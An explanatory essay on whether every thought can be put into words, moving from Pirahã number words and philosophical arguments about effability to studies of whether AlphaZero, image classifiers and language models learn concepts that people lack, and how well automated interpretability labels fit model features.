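In *Number as a cognitive technology* (2008), Frank, Everett and colleagues found that the language had even fewer number words than Gordon thought. They showed people one spool of thread and added more, one at a time, asking how many there were. Everybody called a single spool *hói*, which looked like a word for one. But when the researchers started with ten spools and took them away, people used *hói* for as many as six, so it seems to mean something like "few" or "fewer".

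Despite this, the 14 adults they tested were nearly perfect at matching rows of spools with balloons, as long as they could pair the objects directly:

| What participants had to match | Correct trials |
|---|---|
| An evenly spaced row | 54 of 56 |
| A row broken into uneven groups | 50 of 56 |
| A row pointing away from them | 24 of 56 |
| A row that the researcher then hid | 24 of 56 |
| Spools dropped one by one into a cup | 12 of 36 |

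Frank and colleagues suspect that Gordon's batteries rolled about on an uneven surface. They argue that the Pirahã understand exact quantity, since people who thought only in rough amounts would not have put out exactly the right number of balloons. They see number words as a tool for remembering an exact quantity or carrying it from one place to another. But the results don't show that the Pirahã have a concept of seven, because a person can give every spool its own balloon without any idea of how many there are.

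The dispute has continued. *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, which compares three studies of the Pirahã, concludes that language is fundamental to recognising exact quantities above three. Globeistan's *Not as simple as 1, 2, 3* describes work by Caleb Everett and Keren Madora that might explain some of the disagreement. Madora had spent months teaching basic arithmetic in one village, using invented words for the numbers four to ten, and people there became better at matching quantities. The improvement may have come from the new words, the months of practice, or both.

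Studies of other groups mostly suggest that number words extend what people can do with exact quantities. *Exact and approximate arithmetic in an Amazonian indigene group* (2004) reports that speakers of Mundurukú, which has no words for numbers above five, could compare and add large quantities approximately but failed at exact arithmetic beyond four or five. *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Kamaiura Sabino and colleagues, 2026) discusses research on the Tsimane' of Bolivia, some of whom count only to about 20 while others count past 40. Both groups did fairly well at simple matching. In harder tasks, those who counted only to about 20 seemed to switch to estimating for quantities above the highest number they could count to.

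A spatial strategy can sometimes take the place of number words, though. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* cites a study in which Australian children whose languages have no words for high exact numbers did as well as English-speaking children from Melbourne. The children without these words relied on the spatial arrangement of the objects, which the Melbourne children rarely did.

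Researchers can also be wrong about which words a language lacks. According to an earlier description, Awetý, another Amazonian language, had only five or ten number terms. Da Silva Sinha and colleagues found twenty, and the 12 speakers they tested handled exact numbers in that range about as well as 12 speakers of Brazilian Portuguese.

### The case for effability

In the 1970s, the philosopher Jerrold Katz gave the best-known defence of effability, the claim that every thought is the meaning of some sentence in every natural language. The main support for this claim is that speakers can always make a longer sentence, and the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its parts, so a limited stock of words can express an unlimited number of thoughts. The linguist Ronald Langacker gave the example of a unicorn with a flower growing out of each nostril. No language needs a word for that,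 but anyone who reads the phrase understands it immediately.

In principle, a phrase can stand in for a missing number word, but larger numbers need much more complicated phrases. A language without the word "two" could still express it as "a thing, and a different thing, and nothing else". "Seven" works the same way, but the speaker has to make clear that each of the seven things is different from all the others, which takes 21 comparisons, and hardly anyone could follow the resulting phrase. The speaker also needs a way to express ideas like "different" and "nothing else". Linguists dispute whether Pirahã has enough of these parts. Daniel Everett has argued that it has no words for "all" or "each" and that its speakers do not place one phrase inside another, but other linguists reject his analysis.

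Katz argued that gaps in a language's vocabulary are temporary. Nobody in 1800 could have said in English that neutrinos have little mass, but physicists later added the word "neutrino" without turning English into a different language. *Making up numbers in Pano languages* describes a similar, recent change in Amazonia. Most Pano languages have established words only for one and two, and their speakers have begun building new, often complex number expressions and borrowing Spanish ones.

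This defence works only if new words are allowed. Anyone who can think of something can make up a word for it, so this version of effability is hard to refute but fairly weak. The stronger version is that speakers can express every thought with the words they already have. That requires every concept without a word to have an exact definition in existing words, and exact definitions are hard to find. "Kill" seems to mean "cause to die", but if a gunsmith repairs a sheriff's gun badly and the sheriff then dies in a gunfight because of it, the gunsmith has helped cause a death without killing anybody. Katz himself used this example in an earlier dispute about word meaning.

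### Meanings that depend on experience or practice

A phrase may also fail because the hearer lacks the relevant experience. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked why people cannot describe the aroma of coffee, and whether they lack the words for it. More words would probably not help much, because someone who had never smelled coffee could learn a word for its aroma and still not know what it smells like.

Frank Jackson's story of Mary, published in 1982, illustrates the same point about colour. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn something, even though she already used the word "red" correctly. Some philosophers say she gains an ability, such as imagining red, rather than a new fact. If they are right, she has gained no thought that she couldn't express before.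 If she does gain a new thought, she can express it by pointing at a tomato and saying "red looks like that", but the sentence would mean little to a colleague still in the room.

Words for practices raise a similar problem. Khalilia and colleagues translate the Arabic *suhur* as the meal eaten before dawn, when the daily fast begins. This definition works well for readers who know about Ramadan, but others would need an explanation of the fast and why people keep it. Rissman and colleagues point out that the debate about translation normally assumes that both sides know the subject equally well. The term "speeding ticket" would puzzle a community without cars, but people don't conclude from this that English is untranslatable.

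These cases are compatible with effability if it means only that some sentence has the right meaning. But they rule out the stronger claim that the sentence will get that meaning across to anyone who speaks the language, which is the claim that matters to a person relying on a description.

### More properties than sentences

There is also a mathematical argument that phrases can't express every concept. Some infinite collections have more members than even an endless list of phrases could name.

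We can list every English phrase that picks out a set of whole numbers, shortest first, and use the list to build a new set. The new set includes 1 if the first phrase's set leaves it out, 2 if the second phrase's set leaves it out, and so on. If the list began with "even numbers", "numbers below ten" and "square numbers", the new set would include 1, which is not even, leave out 2, which is below ten, and include 3, which is not a square. The new set differs from the first phrase's set over the number 1, from the second's over 2, and from every other set on the list in the same way, so no phrase on the list picks it out.

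The argument shows that there are more sets of numbers than English phrases. Belonging to each set is a different property, so most properties have no phrase of their own. This holds despite the obvious objection that the last paragraph described, in English, a set that no English phrase is supposed to pick out. The usual reply is that the description relies on the idea of an English phrase picking out a set, and a language cannot fully define this idea for its own phrases without contradiction.

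This may not be a problem for Katz, whose principle is about thoughts. If a human mind can hold only a finite amount of information, nobody could think of most of these sets individually either. Lengths may be a better counterexample, because there are also more possible lengths than phrases, and a person can apparently think of any particular length by looking at a stick and thinking "exactly this long". The person can easily express that thought, but only while the stick is there to point at.

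Ancient Greek had no phrase for the property of tasting better than Diet Pepsi. In *Inexpressible Properties and Propositions* (2006), the philosopher Thomas Hofweber argues that an ancient Greek with a glass of Diet Pepsi could still have expressed the property by saying that something tasted better than *this*. The example therefore doesn't show that English is unable to express properties that later languages will have phrases for. On this version of effability, however, expressing a property can require the right object to be present as well as the right words.

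### Could a whole way of thinking be untranslatable?

The difficulties so far concern particular concepts. Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) considers the more radical possibility that another community's concepts match none of ours, and argues that this idea makes no sense.

If strangers made noises that nobody could translate, we could treat the noises as a language only by supposing that the strangers were saying things, many of them true. But we understand what it is for a foreign sentence to be true through examples such as "the German sentence 'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white," where the second half translates the German. Davidson concluded that we cannot understand truth in a language entirely apart from translation, so we cannot make sense of a language that is "mostly true but untranslatable."

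Davidson gave a different argument against partial failure of translation. A ketch and a yawl are similar sailing boats that differ in the position of the smaller mast. If a friend watches a ketch go by and admires the "yawl", he may have misjudged the mast, or he may use the word differently. We can tell which only by assuming that most of his other beliefs are correct. Interpreting anyone requires this assumption, so we will always find a great deal of agreement, and there will be no sharp line between having different concepts and having different beliefs.

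Davidson accepted that translation can fail locally, because we can make sense of such a failure when translation succeeds elsewhere. His argument therefore does little to show that every missing word has an equivalent phrase. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel also challenged Davidson's argument that translation cannot fail completely. He imagined people whose minds never develop beyond those of nine-year-olds. They could discuss many things with us but never understand general relativity. If one of them argued that no truths could lie beyond their understanding, that person would be wrong, and we might be in the same position compared with some other beings.

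Hofweber's later work offers a way to resist Nagel's conclusion. If facts are independent things, some of them are probably beyond us, just as facts about economics are beyond bees. But Hofweber thinks that "every fact" generalises over what we can say, as a short way of asserting one sentence after another. On that account, it cannot be true that there are facts no human could ever express. He may be right about the word "fact", but the argument seems too easy, because Nagel's nine-year-olds could give it in their own language and general relativity would still be beyond them.

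In *Alien Structure*, Matti Eklund considers languages that are not built from names that refer to things and predicates that describe them. Translators might match some whole sentences in such a language with ours and still find nothing that corresponds to our words. In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), he imagines people who have a word that guides their decisions exactly as "right" guides ours, but applies to different actions. A phrase in our language could specify exactly which actions the word applies to, but it would leave out the word's role in guiding decisions. Translating the word as "right" would keep that role but pick out the wrong actions.

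### Easy to define, hard to use

Nelson Goodman's "grue" is a well-known example of a concept that is easy to put into words but almost impossible to use naturally. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he defined a thing as grue, roughly, if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Suppose the date is tomorrow. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so every one has also been grue. The evidence appears to support "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green". But if all emeralds are grue, then those not examined before tomorrow are blue, which nobody expects.

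Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" is no reason to dismiss the word, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" mean the reverse of "grue": a thing is bleen if someone examines it before the date and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could then define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen", so for them "green" would be the word with a date in it. Goodman's explanation for why we prefer "green" was that it is entrenched, meaning that people have a long record of using it to make predictions. Other philosophers think that green things really do have more in common than grue things, whatever words people use.

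On either explanation, having a definition is not enough. Anyone who has read Goodman's definition can sort a box of stones into grue and not grue, given their colours and the dates when people first examined them, but few would notice that two stones were both grue, or think to mention it.

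## Do networks learn concepts that people do not have?

A neural network learns from different data than a person does, and for a different purpose, so it might come to rely on groupings that people would find as odd as "grue". If networks learned only human concepts, naming their features would only require finding the right word or phrase. The best evidence that they learn other concepts comes from chess, while the best evidence that they mostly don't comes from studies that compare models with one another and with people.

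### Chess ideas that grandmasters lacked

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became far stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through the positions that might follow. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately read many human chess concepts from the network's activations after training. People and AlphaZero presumably found the same ideas because those ideas help win games.

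Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that only AlphaZero had. To check first whether such ideas were likely to exist, they ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted how many independent directions each set of activations covered. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. In another, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. These differences are small, and extra directions need not be meaningful, but the researchers used them to choose which layers to search.

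To find a concept, Schut and colleagues compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero's search preferred with sequences it rejected. If one idea explains the preference, some direction in the activations should score higher along the preferred sequence than along the rejected ones. As in the SAE example, the score is calculated by multiplying the direction and the activations entry by entry and adding the products.

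Suppose an activation has only three numbers. After the first move it is (2, 5, 1) in the preferred sequence and (4, 1, 1) in a rejected one.

| Candidate direction | Score, preferred | Score, rejected | Higher in the preferred sequence? | Total size of entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 4 | No | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 5 | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| (−1, 2, 0) | 8 | −2 | Yes | 3 |

Two directions meet the conditions, and the method picks (0, 1, 0) because it has the smaller value of |v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃|. Minimising this sum keeps most entries at zero, which should leave out anything irrelevant to the idea. In the real calculation, the activations have thousands of numbers, and every move in every pair of sequences adds a condition. Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, and for those the method reverses the conditions.

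The method uses no human labels, so many of the directions it finds will represent familiar ideas or fit only a single position. Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove these directions.

The first filter tested whether a concept was teachable. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of those positions and was tested on the rest. The student learned faster from these positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games, so its improvement did not come merely from copying a stronger player. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

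The researchers had already restricted the search to positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that any concept they found would be one it learned late. The second filter tested for novelty. They tried to rebuild each concept's direction twice, first from the main directions in AlphaZero's games and then from those in human games. A concept passed if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error no matter how many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

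"Novel" therefore means only that human games, as AlphaZero's network represents them, cover the concept less well than AlphaZero's own games do. Some player may still have had the idea. The teachability filter also limits what the study can show, because it removes any concept that examples could not teach to an earlier version of the same program. A concept that no person could ever learn would probably have been among the 97.6% removed, so the study does not show how many such concepts there are.

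### Testing the grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach 13 of the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player got three or four concepts that the others did not. For each concept, the players first solved four puzzles, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved a new set. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

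| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Every player improved, though the fourth hardly did. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If the lessons had no effect and each of the ten changes was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, eight or more would be rises about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the spread of changes across the 13 concepts implies a value of at least 0.3, but the average gain is still more than twice 0.3.

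The improvement is probably real, then, but its cause is less certain. The players may simply have learned to look for strange moves, whatever the concept. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with world champions, who always look for unobvious moves. Having other grandmasters study random AlphaZero positions, as the student network did, would test this, but the study had no such group. With four puzzles per concept, a slightly easier second set could also noticeably raise the scores. Schut and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept, which seems right.

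The players learned the concepts only from examples, without names or descriptions. The examples suggest that the concepts are hard to name. In one position, the natural plan is to keep attacking the black king by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to the square c1 and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and eases the pressure on the king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

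In a puzzle for a different concept, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to attack it, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn push weakens Black's king, which allows White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later. White then stands better, but would be lost if the pawn were still on its original square. The player who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

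Strong players already know each part of this plan. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both standard ideas, though queen sacrifices are rare. Combining them in positions like these seems to be new. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for this concept have in common. AlphaZero may have learned one idea that is hard to put into words, or the direction may mix several. The grandmaster's success on new puzzles is only weak evidence for one idea, because it consists of two correct answers.

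The study's best support may come from Go. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game astonished commentators. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research showing that human players have since improved by breaking away from traditional strategies. This evidence covers far more people than the study's four grandmasters, and it suggests that people can learn a machine's ideas by studying its play, even if nobody has named them.

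Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found signs of a larger gap inside a different chess network, one that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in its deeper layers. They call the deeper representations alien. But the drop in accuracy does not show that the network learned non-human concepts, because the deeper layers have to produce a move and may discard information that is no longer needed.

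### Image patterns that people cannot see

An older argument for non-human concepts comes from image recognition. An adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that it looks the same to a person, but a network misclassifies it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that networks make these mistakes because they respond to real patterns in the data, though many researchers had regarded the mistakes as bugs. The paper called these patterns "non-robust features" because the patterns predict the right answer well, but a tiny change to the picture can make them predict the wrong one.

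The main experiment used pictures whose labels looked wrong to people. For instance, the researchers might alter a photograph of a dog until a trained network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures could still classify ordinary photographs. Only a pattern that people can't see connected the altered pictures to their labels, so the same pattern must also occur in photographs of real cats.

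A pattern like this is a concept by the definition used so far, because it groups pictures in a way that is useful for prediction. People can specify it without being able to use it. Even if someone wrote down the value of every pixel in an alteration, a reader could not see which photographs share the pattern.

Later work narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that a useful feature should also help networks trained in other ways, and finds that non-robust features are much less useful to networks trained without labels. They may be closer to shortcuts for one kind of training. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that exploit non-robust features from those that use no pattern in the data and only exploit a flaw in one particular network. So an odd response does not always indicate a hidden concept. But neither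 paper undermines the evidence from the mislabelled pictures, because a network could not have learned from them unless some of the invisible patterns were real.

### Are all models learning the same thing?

Under the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Minyoung Huh and colleagues in 2024, models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, even when they differ in design and training data. Some models are trained only on pictures and others only on text, but the pictures and text come from the same world. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains the idea, better models represent the structure of that world more accurately, so their representations also become more alike. If the same structure has shaped human brains, capable models should end up with many of our concepts.

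Researchers can't test this by comparing activations number by number, because two models may have lists of different lengths in no common order. They compare relations instead, much as Thompson and colleagues did with word embeddings. Huh and colleagues gave two models the same items, such as pictures for one and their captions for the other. For each item they listed its *k* nearest neighbours in each model and calculated

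overlap = (number of neighbours on both lists) ÷ *k*

and then averaged over all the items. If each list has ten neighbours and the models agree on three, the overlap for that item is 0.3. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities between all pairs of items, near and far. A more practical test, which *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) mentions, is to stitch the early layers of one model to the later layers of another and see whether the combination works.

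These measures can disagree. Suppose two very simple models place six things along a line:

| | Cat | Dog | Apple | Pear | Car | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 21 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 4 | 5 |

Every item has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap is perfect with *k* = 1. But model A puts animals close to fruit and far from vehicles, while model B does the opposite.

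Something like this seems to happen in real models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argued that much of the apparent convergence was an artefact of how researchers calculated it. Similarity scores can be high by chance, especially for large models. Researchers often report the best match between any two layers, and a larger model has more layers to choose from. Gröger and colleagues estimated the effect of chance by shuffling the items in one model, so that its "cat" might be paired with the other model's "lorry", and measuring the similarity again. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, after they corrected for chance, larger models were still more alike in which items they placed close together. But scores on global measures such as CKA, which also depend on how close the items are, no longer rose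 much with model size. Lewis and colleagues found a similar pattern in human languages.

The dispute about global similarity is still open. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed that applying the correction to the best score over many layers can itself remove the trend. They conclude only that this evidence doesn't rule out global convergence between models.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) raises a more basic worry about CKA. Among language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, trained models had an average similarity of 0.612, but models with random weights scored 0.864. Untrained models have learned nothing, so their similarity must come from their common design and the inputs. The trained models were most alike in the layers that process the input and on problems they failed to solve. These results suggest that raw CKA scores are poor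 evidence of shared concepts but don't affect the corrected results about neighbours.

Even perfect agreement between models would not show that they agree with people. Many models have similar designs and overlapping training data, so they could easily share a concept that nobody has. In the work of Ilyas and colleagues, for example, a second network could learn from image patterns that the first had found, while people saw only mislabelled dogs. The hypothesis supports using human labels only if models also converge with people, which researchers have to test separately.

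### Which is the odd one out?

Psychologists can study how people group objects by showing someone three things, such as a carrot, a hat and a cow, and asking which is least like the other two. From millions of answers, they can score every object on a few dozen dimensions, such as how closely it relates to food or how round it is, choosing scores that predict people's answers. The same procedure works on models, so the two sets of dimensions are easy to compare.

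In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million judgements about 1,854 objects from each of two models and compared them with a similar number from people. They gave pictures to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 and descriptions to ChatGPT-3.5, both of which are now old models. They used 66 dimensions for each model to match the 66 that earlier work had found in people.

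| | People | Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | ChatGPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices the dimensions predicted (chance: 33%) | 64.1% | 63.4% | 56.7% |
| Highest score possible, given inconsistent answers | 67.2% | 73.8% | 65.1% |
| Objects matched to the right one of 18 categories (chance: about 10%) | 87.1% | 78.3% | 83.4% |

A few dozen dimensions capture most of the pattern in each set of choices, and they sort objects into familiar categories. Dimensions for animals, food, technology and transport appeared in all three sets. Some dimensions appeared only in people's choices, including those for white, red, black and tube-shaped things, while others, including those for vegetables, frozen treats, headwear and livestock, appeared only in the models' choices.

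The model-only dimensions are familiar to people, since English has a word or short phrase for each. Du and colleagues point out that people can also tell vegetables from other food, but may treat both simply as food when comparing objects. This suggests that the models differ from people mainly in which familiar distinctions they emphasize. The labels make the dimensions seem to match English slightly better than they do, because Du and colleagues gave each dimension a single interpretation even though each reflects several properties.

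Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, examined more closely whether such labels fit. They studied VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, and found 70 dimensions in it, compared with 68 in people. Twelve volunteers labelled the network's dimensions by looking at pictures that scored high on them, and most of the labels seemed sensible. The labels also passed the usual checks: highlighting the part of a picture that mattered, generating pictures to maximise a dimension, and altering a colour or shape and watching the score change.

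The network resembled people less closely in the direct comparison. Its similarities correlated with people's at 0.55 overall, and the best-matched individual dimensions reached about 0.80. Both had a dimension that looked like "animals". Animals consistently scored high on people's dimension, but on the network's, some animals scored very low, and cages and mesh scored high. The network's "string" dimension also responded to things that weren't string. A person who checked only the strongest examples would have accepted both of the network's labels.

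VGG-16 also relied more than people do on how things look, whereas the models that Du and colleagues tested relied on it less. This makes sense if a model's concepts depend on what it learned from, since VGG-16 learned to classify pictures and ChatGPT-3.5 learned from text. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found in *Human alignment of neural network representations* that a vision model's size and design barely affected how well it matched human judgements, while its training data and objective mattered a good deal. The models they tested represented food and animals well, but not royal or sports-related objects.

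The most informative study so far compares models both with each other and with people. Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, extracted 50 dimensions from each of 162 vision models and measured how often each dimension turned up in the other models. They then showed volunteers a sample of 1,059 dimensions and asked whether each had to do with meaning, appearance, both or neither. The volunteers answered "neither" for only 4% of the most widely shared dimensions, compared with 78% of the least shared. The shared dimensions also predicted people's odd-one-out choices better, getting 42% right compared with 37% for the rest and 33% for guessing.

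These results support the convergence view, since the dimensions that models share are mostly ones people can recognise. But removing an unrecognisable dimension typically damaged the reconstruction of a model's similarities about as much as removing a shared one. Some unrecognisable dimensions may be artefacts of the method, because extracted features can vary between analyses, though repeated runs on the same model mostly agreed here. Even so, a list of only the dimensions people can name would leave out a substantial part of how each model sorts pictures.

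### Concepts in language models

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they are more likely than a chess program to share human concepts. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that the structure of concepts in such models predicts people's judgements and resembles patterns of brain activity. *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* tested newer models and found that similarity ratings from GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were highly but not perfectly aligned with people's. But the models did not reproduce the variation between individuals, so they may resemble an average person more than any particular one.

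Networks can also lack parts of concepts that people have. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 words. Models that had learned only from language matched people well on features unrelated to the senses and movement, but poorly on sensory and motor ones. A model may therefore use the word "coffee" correctly and still lack part of what people mean by it. Someone who labels one of the model's internal features "coffee" is then likely to overestimate what that feature represents.

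Models may also divide up familiar categories differently from people. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) examines the balance between simplicity and detail. Someone who hears about a large brown Labrador barking near a playground may remember only "big scary dog near kids", which is shorter but omits the breed and colour. The models in the study formed broad categories much like people's but were worse at finer distinctions, such as how typical a robin or a penguin is as a bird. By a statistical measure of compression, the models' categories were more efficient than people's. Shani and colleagues think people accept some inefficiency to keep detail that is useful in context, though they acknowledge that their measures don't capture everything about human concepts.

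All these comparisons begin with words or objects that people already know. They can show that a model's "bird" differs from a person's, but they are unlikely to find a concept unrelated to any category on the list. Schut and colleagues designed their search to find such concepts, in a program that had never learned from people. The two lines of research therefore give different impressions, and both may be right. Current language models probably share most everyday concepts with people, at least roughly. The gap is likely to be larger where a system learns mainly from its own results, and some researchers expect it to widen as systems become more capable.

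### Proofs that people can read

People can read a proof found by an AI system without learning which concepts the system used to find it. In 2026, AI systems produced computer-checked proofs of results that people had not managed to reach. A computer can check a proof only if every definition and step is in a formal language, which people can also read. Even these results can therefore be written in shared notation, with any new terms defined from old ones. Similarly, the chess notation "Qc1" records AlphaZero's queen move exactly, but a player can copy the move without understanding the plan.

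## How well do short labels fit the features found in language models?

If language models share most everyday concepts with people, words for many of their features should already exist, but the labels in use may not be the right words. An SAE can have millions of features, too many for people to label by hand, so language models write the labels instead. These labels usually get the topic roughly right. They are much less reliable for telling similar features apart or for predicting what will happen when somebody changes a feature.

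### How automated interpretability works

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model, and then score them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, developed a cheaper version of this procedure, called automated interpretability, for SAE features:

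1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of ordinary text and record where each feature is active.
2. Show a second model 40 short passages that activate one feature, with the active words marked, and ask it to describe what they have in common. Its answer is the label.
3. Give the label and some new passages to a judge, which is also a language model, and ask which passages activate the feature.
4. Compare the judge's answers with the feature's real activity.

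The detection score is the share of the judge's answers that are correct. Half of the test passages activate the feature, so guessing gives about 0.5. Suppose a feature responds only to coffee, but its label is "hot drinks". The judge sees ten passages: five about coffee, one about tea and four unrelated to hot drinks. It picks the coffee passages and the tea passage, so nine of its ten answers are correct and the score is 0.9. If the tea passage had been about football instead, the same label would have scored 1.

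Other scores give the judge a different task. In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with certain words marked and decides whether the label describes those words. Bills and colleagues used simulation, in which the judge predicts how active the unit will be at every token. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activity. Paulo and colleagues estimated that labelling a million features would cost $200, and that scoring 100,000 of them would cost $588 by detection and at least $3,600 by simulation. They also asked people to rate 81 labels, and found that fuzzing scores correlated best with these ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

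A few of their labels, slightly shortened, show what the numbers mean in practice:

| Label | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Feminine singular pronouns and nouns indicating female presence | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| A pronoun that signals the start of a quotation | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Nouns that refer to people, places, ideas or concepts | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Verbs indicating necessity, ability, preparedness or opportunity | 0.63 | 0.59 |

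The third label covers most nouns in English, so it's not surprising that it hardly helped the judge.

The choice of passages in the second step affects the label. When Paulo and colleagues used only the passages that activated a feature most strongly, the labels were concise and specific but missed much of the feature's weaker activity. When they used passages from the whole range of activation strengths, the labels covered more of that activity, but some were too broad to be informative.

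### High scores for inaccurate labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the labels that Bills and colleagues produced. They took 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6% by score. For each neuron, they wrote sentences that fitted the label and searched a large collection of text for phrases that activated the neuron. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the sentences that fitted its label, and only 50% of the phrases that activated it fitted the label. A neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to a sentence about Wednesday but not to one about Thursday, and one labelled "color-related words" responded to violet and pink but not to magenta.

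The original scores did not reflect these errors because they were based on only ten passages per neuron, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but random passages rarely mention 2001. If one passage in a thousand does, five random passages have about a 0.5% chance of exposing the mistake.

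More recent scores have a different problem, in that a method can score well without using the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing scores for 500 GPT-2 small features on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts features and their labels. The software had cropped each activating passage around the feature's strongest response, so the peak fell on the middle token in 91% of passages. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked scored 0.979, while the language models given the labels scored 0.838.

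Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. The rule's score fell to 0.880 when the passages that did not activate the feature had random marks. The judges don't seem to have used the rule, since they rarely gave its answer in the few cases where it was wrong. The labels may therefore be as good as their scores suggest, though the scores can't confirm this.

Chen also ran a fairer test on passages cut from ordinary text at random points. For 49 features, a judge's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the features' actual activity. When Chen shuffled the labels among the features, this fell to 0.013. The labels therefore contain information about the features, but a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in activity. Some of the shortfall may come from the judge, because an open model with 8 billion parameters scored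 only 0.194 on the same kind of test.

### Predicting the effect of a change

People who label features often want to change them, for example to make a model write less about some subject. But a label written from activating passages describes when a feature is active, which may not match how the feature affects the model's output.

Huang and colleagues tested neuron labels by copying neuron activity from one input to another. Suppose a model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, giving them the activity they had for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers ran similar tests on numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. In most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels did no better than neurons chosen at random. Neurons whose measured activity tracked the relevant words did much better, so useful neurons existed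 but the labels did not help find them. Even then, changing the model's answer took hundreds of neurons, so single neurons may be the wrong units to label.

Paulo and colleagues found an SAE feature in Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, that makes the model produce words to do with reputation. A label based on the passages that activate the feature had a detection score of only 0.6, because those passages share only the likelihood that such a word comes next, which is hard to see from reading them. A label based on the feature's effect would be simple and accurate. Across the features they tested, those with lower fuzzing scores tended slightly to have effects that were easier to describe.

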